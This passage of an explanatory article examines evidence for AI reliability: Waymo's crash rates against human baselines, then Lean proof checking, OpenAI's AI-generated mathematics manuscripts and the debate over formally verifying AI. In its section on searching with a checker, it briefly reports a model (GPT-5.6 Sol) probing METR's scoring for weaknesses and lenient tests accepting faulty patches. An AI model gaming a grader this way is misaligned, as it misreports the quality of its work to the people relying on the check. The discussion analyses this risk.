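Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions. Injury crashes of this type fell by 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. This makes sense if other drivers cause many rear-end crashes, since a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

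### Building the human baseline

The reductions are only as accurate as the estimate of how often people crash. Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, and it leaves out freeways because it does not yet have enough freeway miles of its own. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense districts.

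A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or the cars involved in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts the crashes of its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the second rate. Using the first would make a robotaxi that crashed as often as everyone else look twice as dangerous.

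People also fail to report many crashes. The US government estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises its figure for human drivers' injury crashes to account for this. Without that correction, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not correct the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they should in those comparisons.

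Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline. His example in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) is comparing driving in easy conditions with an average that includes dangerous ones. The human average that Waymo uses also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so its result doesn't show that its cars are safer than a careful driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover.

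### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has not yet been published in a journal. The study used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read the description of each of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or possibly in 22% of cases.

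Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction is 68%, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% to account for chance variation in the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

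The results by city show how much the baseline matters. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes are 71% fewer in Phoenix and 90% fewer in San Francisco. A likely reason for the difference is that the IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo's baseline gives extra weight to the busy streets its cars use. The studies also cover different years and kinds of crash. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but there were too few crashes for this to mean much.

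Across all the cities combined, the IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. This is good evidence that Waymo's main result does not come from its choice of baseline. Both studies share a weakness, though, because their mileage data comes from Waymo.

Insurance claims are another check, because they do not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles alone do not explain Waymo's record.

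One remaining objection is that robotaxis often travel empty between trips, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the IIHS study's limits, along with the absence of freeway driving, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

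### Why deaths are still undecided

Waymo has enough data to compare its cars with human drivers on injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments, but it says it does not have enough to compare them on deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely have been distinguishable from an average one.

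The record is not perfect if every death counts regardless of fault. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. With one death, the distance needed to match the national rate rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that distance by the spring of 2027 if there were no more deaths. In Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman says it will take about a billion miles to know. The national rate is also only a rough guide because it includes freeways and motorcycles.

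### What made the evidence possible

Waymo could collect this evidence because its cars do one job, driving on mapped roads in chosen cities, none of which gets much snow. The results apply only there, so in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer "on a limited scale." The failures are also well defined, since people seldom argue about whether an airbag went off, even if they may argue about who caused the crash.

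The law also helped, because since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, so Waymo cannot simply leave out the bad ones. However, no national rule requires companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its own voluntarily, but the IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report. This method can show that a relatively small share of a company's crashes happen at intersections, but not how often its cars crash overall.

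Waymo also expanded gradually. Teoh and colleagues report that its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. At the human rate in Waymo's baseline, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, driving 800,000 miles without an injury crash is enough to show that a car is no worse. A small fleet can therefore provide evidence about injuries before a large one exposes many people to the risk. Waymo had to base its early decisions to remove the driver on other evidence, including simulations. In one, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a driver with its software. The software avoided every crash that the replaced driver had started and 82% of those that someone else had started. Waymo ran this test itself, and real driving was still needed to confirm the results.

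Finally, a car in a confusing situation can contact a person for advice, so the crash rates describe the cars together with their remote staff. Passengers need to know this combined rate, but it is weak evidence of how the software would perform without help.

### Failures that crash rates miss

In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes how hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and blocked traffic. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. This check worked well when a single car needed it, but during the power cut so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late.

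Millions of miles of driving provide little evidence about events like this one. The miles behind the injury figures are close to independent, because a collision in Phoenix does not make one in Los Angeles more likely. A power cut affects every car in the city at once, so the record contains only a handful of trials of how the cars handle one, however far they have driven. A stalled car also adds to the injury count only if someone hits it, though it could delay an ambulance.

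Crash statistics leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a similar case in Atlanta, and in December Waymo recalled its software, which meant updating it. According to the district, some of the cars passed buses after Waymo had already sent out a correction. None of these cases entered the crash statistics, because the cars did not hit anyone.

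Investigators also look at individual crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Teoh and colleagues note that two earlier crashes were enough to close other companies' programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although NHTSA's data showed no crashes at such sites in Phoenix. Koopman argues that people care about how the risk is distributed and whether a car drives negligently, in addition to the total number of crashes.

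### What an update does to old evidence

The miles calculation assumes that the car stays the same. Strigini states this assumption explicitly and extends it to how people use the car. Koopman notes that every software update, which might come as often as weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, as could any change in the surroundings.

Waymo combines all its software versions in one figure, as researchers have done for older safety features such as automatic braking. This could hide a bad release. In early 2026, Waymo was driving about 3.9 million miles a week. If one week's software had twice the human rate of injury crashes, there would be about 29 that week instead of the usual two or three. Yet Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to just under 80%.

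Waymo would see the problem if it looked at that week by itself. Rarer problems would take longer to detect. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in a week's 3.9 million miles, so a release that was no better than people would stand out within days. Showing that a release matches the human rate for serious injuries takes about 14 million miles without one, or nearly four weeks of driving. For deaths, it takes 275 million miles, or well over a year. If the software changes every few weeks, no single version will drive far enough to show whether it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

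Old evidence still counts for something if the new version resembles the old one. Actuaries combine the two with a method called credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies to cars that move into new areas. In its simplest form, the estimate is

Z × new rate + (1 − Z) × old rate

where Z grows from 0 towards 1 as new data come in. Suppose the old software had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the new version has had 1.5 in its first few days. With Z at 0.2, the estimate is about 0.84. This keeps a few unlucky days from causing a panic, but it also slows the response if the update really did make the car worse. The right weight depends on how much the update changed the car's behaviour, which is hard to know in advance.

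Waymo addresses this by testing every new version against set criteria before release, using simulation among other methods. If many versions in a row pass these tests and then have good crash records, that is some reason to trust the tests for the next version. The school bus cases show that this process can miss a specific fault even when average safety is excellent.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

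Few of these conditions hold for a chatbot. Its users may ask about anything, so there is no equivalent of a mapped city. The developer knows how many questions people ask but not how many answers were wrong, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. No regulator receives a report each time a chatbot gives someone false information about their symptoms.

A company that uses a model for one job can recreate many of the conditions Waymo had. It can limit the model to refund requests, define what counts as a wrong refund, begin with a few customers and let the model pass doubtful cases to staff. It also has to look for mistakes, since a wrong refund is easier to overlook than a crash. At 500 requests a day, the company can collect the 3,000 error-free cases needed for an error-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 in six days, so it can repeat the test after each update. A limit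 of 1 in a million would take more than 16 years, far longer than the model would be in use.

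## Mathematical proofs: checking the answer instead of the system

Waymo had to drive millions of miles to show how often its cars crash, and every software update weakens that evidence. A system's failure rate matters much less if its users can check each answer before relying on it. Suppose someone asks a language model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, and it answers 89 and 97. Multiplying them shows that the answer is right, even if the model gets most such questions wrong. Mathematicians can similarly use a computer to check long proofs.

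### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. One of the most widely used is Lean, which is also a programming language. The user writes the claim as a formal statement, in which every symbol has an exact definition, and then writes the proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, a few axioms, and facts that it has already checked.

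This complete Lean proof shows that the order of addition does not matter:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before := is the statement that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b (0, 1, 2 and so on). The part after := is the proof, which applies Nat.add_comm, a fact from Lean's library. The kernel checks that this fact gives exactly the equation in the statement. If someone changed the equation to a + b = b + b, the kernel would reject the proof.

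A research proof may need many thousands of lines, but the kernel that checks it is small enough for experts to read, and programmers have written independent versions that can recheck its work. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. One project on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, accepts contributions from AI agents on the grounds that even a hostile agent cannot corrupt the library, because the kernel rechecks each contribution.

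Someone writing a proof in Lean can mark a gap with the keyword "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. In August 2026 OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten research results, and Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no such gaps.

### What a successful check guarantees

If the kernel accepts a proof that has no gaps or extra axioms, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. The guarantee covers every case in the statement. For example, the theorem about addition holds for infinitely many pairs of numbers, which testing could not show.

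The check does not show that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Lean therefore accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who used natural numbers to represent bank balances could prove valid theorems that wrongly assume no account is ever overdrawn. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions, although these are usually much shorter than the proof. Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems divides the work this way, with careful review for new problems and software checks for solutions.

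A successful check also does not show that a proof written in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument relied on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked the chatbot to turn the argument into Lean code, it produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel accepted this new proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

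Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve for every program. Like Hansen's earlier theorem about stable neural networks, this does not rule out success in most practical cases, so an AI translator could still do well on most mathematical papers.

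### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems the company gave the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions of special cases for another 27%.

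After early withdrawals, 719 manuscripts remained, and OpenAI had Lean proofs for 300 of their main results, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that percentage in late November. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain problems and promised to fix them quickly.

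OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, as the blogger thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks the company should have announced the results with Lean proofs first.

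Three withdrawals are less than 1% of the manuscripts without Lean proofs, but that figure includes only the fatal errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Checking the rest will be slow. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Experts cannot confirm a proof or find its mistakes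 if they cannot follow it.

One of the most striking claims is a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He was reacting on the day of the release, so his comment indicates how important the proof would be but does not confirm that it is correct. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

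Even the manuscripts with Lean proofs need some human checking. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

Disputes over two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems show how such mismatches arise. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down even when the flow starts out smooth. Its AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write and check it in Lean, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved, pending review.

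Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found different arguments. One step in the paper limits the size of a function and its derivatives (rates of change) using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it does not confirm the paper's stronger claim. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different method.

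None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why cannot assume that Lean has checked the paper's proof steps.

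The second dispute is about whether a proof answers the question. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between elementary particles. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it, and the committee later released the Lean code. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only "weak existence", which roughly means that a series of approximations has a limit, but not necessarily one with the properties physicists need.

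The official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes weak existence unless the proof also establishes such properties. OpenAI had described its result as part of the prize problem, which Woit calls extremely misleading. His objection concerns what the formal statement means, so it would stand even if every line of the Lean code were correct.

### Searching with a checker

A model that is usually wrong can still be useful with a good checker. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose such a checker as a remedy for language models' unreliability in mathematics. The model keeps writing formal proofs until the checker accepts one.

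Suppose a model finds the right answer once in 20 tries, the tries are independent, and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance that 90 tries all fail is

0.95^90 ≈ 1%

so the search succeeds in about 99% of cases within 90 tries. In the other 1%, the user gets no answer, which is usually better than a wrong one.

Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. On each try, the chance of a right answer is 5%, and the chance of a wrong answer that the checker accepts is 0.95 × 1%, or 0.95%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

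0.95/(5 + 0.95) ≈ 16%

The search now ends with a right answer in only about 84% of cases. In nearly all the others, the user gets a wrong answer that has passed the check.

The harder the problem, the more the checker's mistakes matter:

| Model's success rate per try | Wrong share of accepted answers, checker accepts 1% of bad answers | Wrong share, checker accepts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
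| 1 in 20 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% |

If the model can't solve the problem, a checker that accepts 1% of bad answers still has about a 60% chance of accepting at least one in 90 tries.

The same thing happens when someone tries many different problems. Suppose a model solves 372 of 4,000 problems and writes wrong proofs for the other 3,628. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong proofs would let through about 36 of them, and nearly 9% of the published results would be false. This is only an illustration, because the error rate of the checks on OpenAI's manuscripts without Lean proofs is unknown.

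In practice, a checker's mistakes are seldom random. The overly lenient SWE-bench tests would accept the same faulty patch every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for weaknesses in METR's scoring. More tries, or more training against the same checker, give a model more chances to find such a weakness. The tries may not be independent either, since some agents make the same mistake every time.

### Proofs about programs

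Proof assistants can also check ordinary software if someone writes a specification, but even a one-line specification has to be complete. If a specification for sorting a list required only that the output be in ascending order, and not that it contain the same items as the input, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. A model that searches for any program the checker will accept could easily find that program first.

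Proofs of larger programs have taken a lot of labor. In 2009 researchers finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and the work took around 20 person-years, including developing the tools. With AI models that can write such proofs, the work could take far less labor. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that technology companies hope to use these models to check chip designs and control software for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

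### Robustness proofs for neural networks

For a neural network, a typical goal is to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. In the simplified cat-and-dog classifier described earlier, changing every pixel by up to 0.01 can shift the total by at most 10. If a photograph has a total of 12, the total stays positive, so the answer stays "cat". This proves that the classifier is robust to changes of this size on that photograph, even if an attacker knows all the weights.

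Real networks are harder to verify because their units often switch on or off depending on the input. With 300 such units, there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification tools avoid checking them all by calculating a range of possible values for each unit, but these ranges can become much too wide. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a tool that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −2 to 2. After many layers, the ranges may be so wide that the tool can't prove a network is robust even when it is.

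In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 units each, designed for a drone collision-avoidance system. For most of these networks, they proved that the advice would never be "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. This is a useful guarantee about a rare and dangerous situation, but it covers only the property they specified, and a network can have a proven property and still give wrong answers. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust, because changing the picture never changes its answer.

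### The dispute over verifying AI systems

The case for formal verification of AI rests largely on the limits of testing. A proof covers every input within its assumptions, including the rare ones an attacker would look for, so it can rule out a failure without billions of trials. A small program can also check a proof written by an untrusted AI model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that developers write a model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe, and that a verifier then prove that the AI system meets the specification under that world model.

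Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on automatically generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal verification as one method among several but argues that its advocates claim too much for it. He points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than today's verification tools can usefully handle. Some proofs also treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, and he considers their conclusions irrelevant to real models, in which rounding can cause errors.

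He objects that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem to the model of the world. Someone still has to show that this model matches reality closely enough, and he would rather developers spent their time working out directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Biologists do not understand the human body nearly well enough to write a specification of that safety, and he describes the proposal as asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

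Another proposal is to use AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified software but doubts that it can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks people would soon turn a restricted AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a robot carry out the answers.

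These objections are strong against proving that a whole language model is safe, but weaker against narrower proofs. A shop could prove that its payment software rejects every refund above $100, whatever the language model requests. The proof would concern a short program with a clear specification, so the size of the language model would not matter. It would limit the shop's loss on each request, but it would not show that any particular refund was right.

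### Tasks without a formal specification

Nobody can write a formal specification of good advice for a patient with a headache. Software can check parts of an answer, such as whether a dose exceeds the permitted maximum, but it cannot detect from the conversation whether the patient left out an important symptom. Such omissions were a common reason the advice went wrong in the Oxford trial.

Judging research poses the same problem, even in mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a Lean check doesn't establish that a result is new or important. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects some of OpenAI's results to have practical uses eventually, if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in them. Experts have to read the results to find out which ones are worth that effort, and the same kind of human review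 was already holding up software teams.
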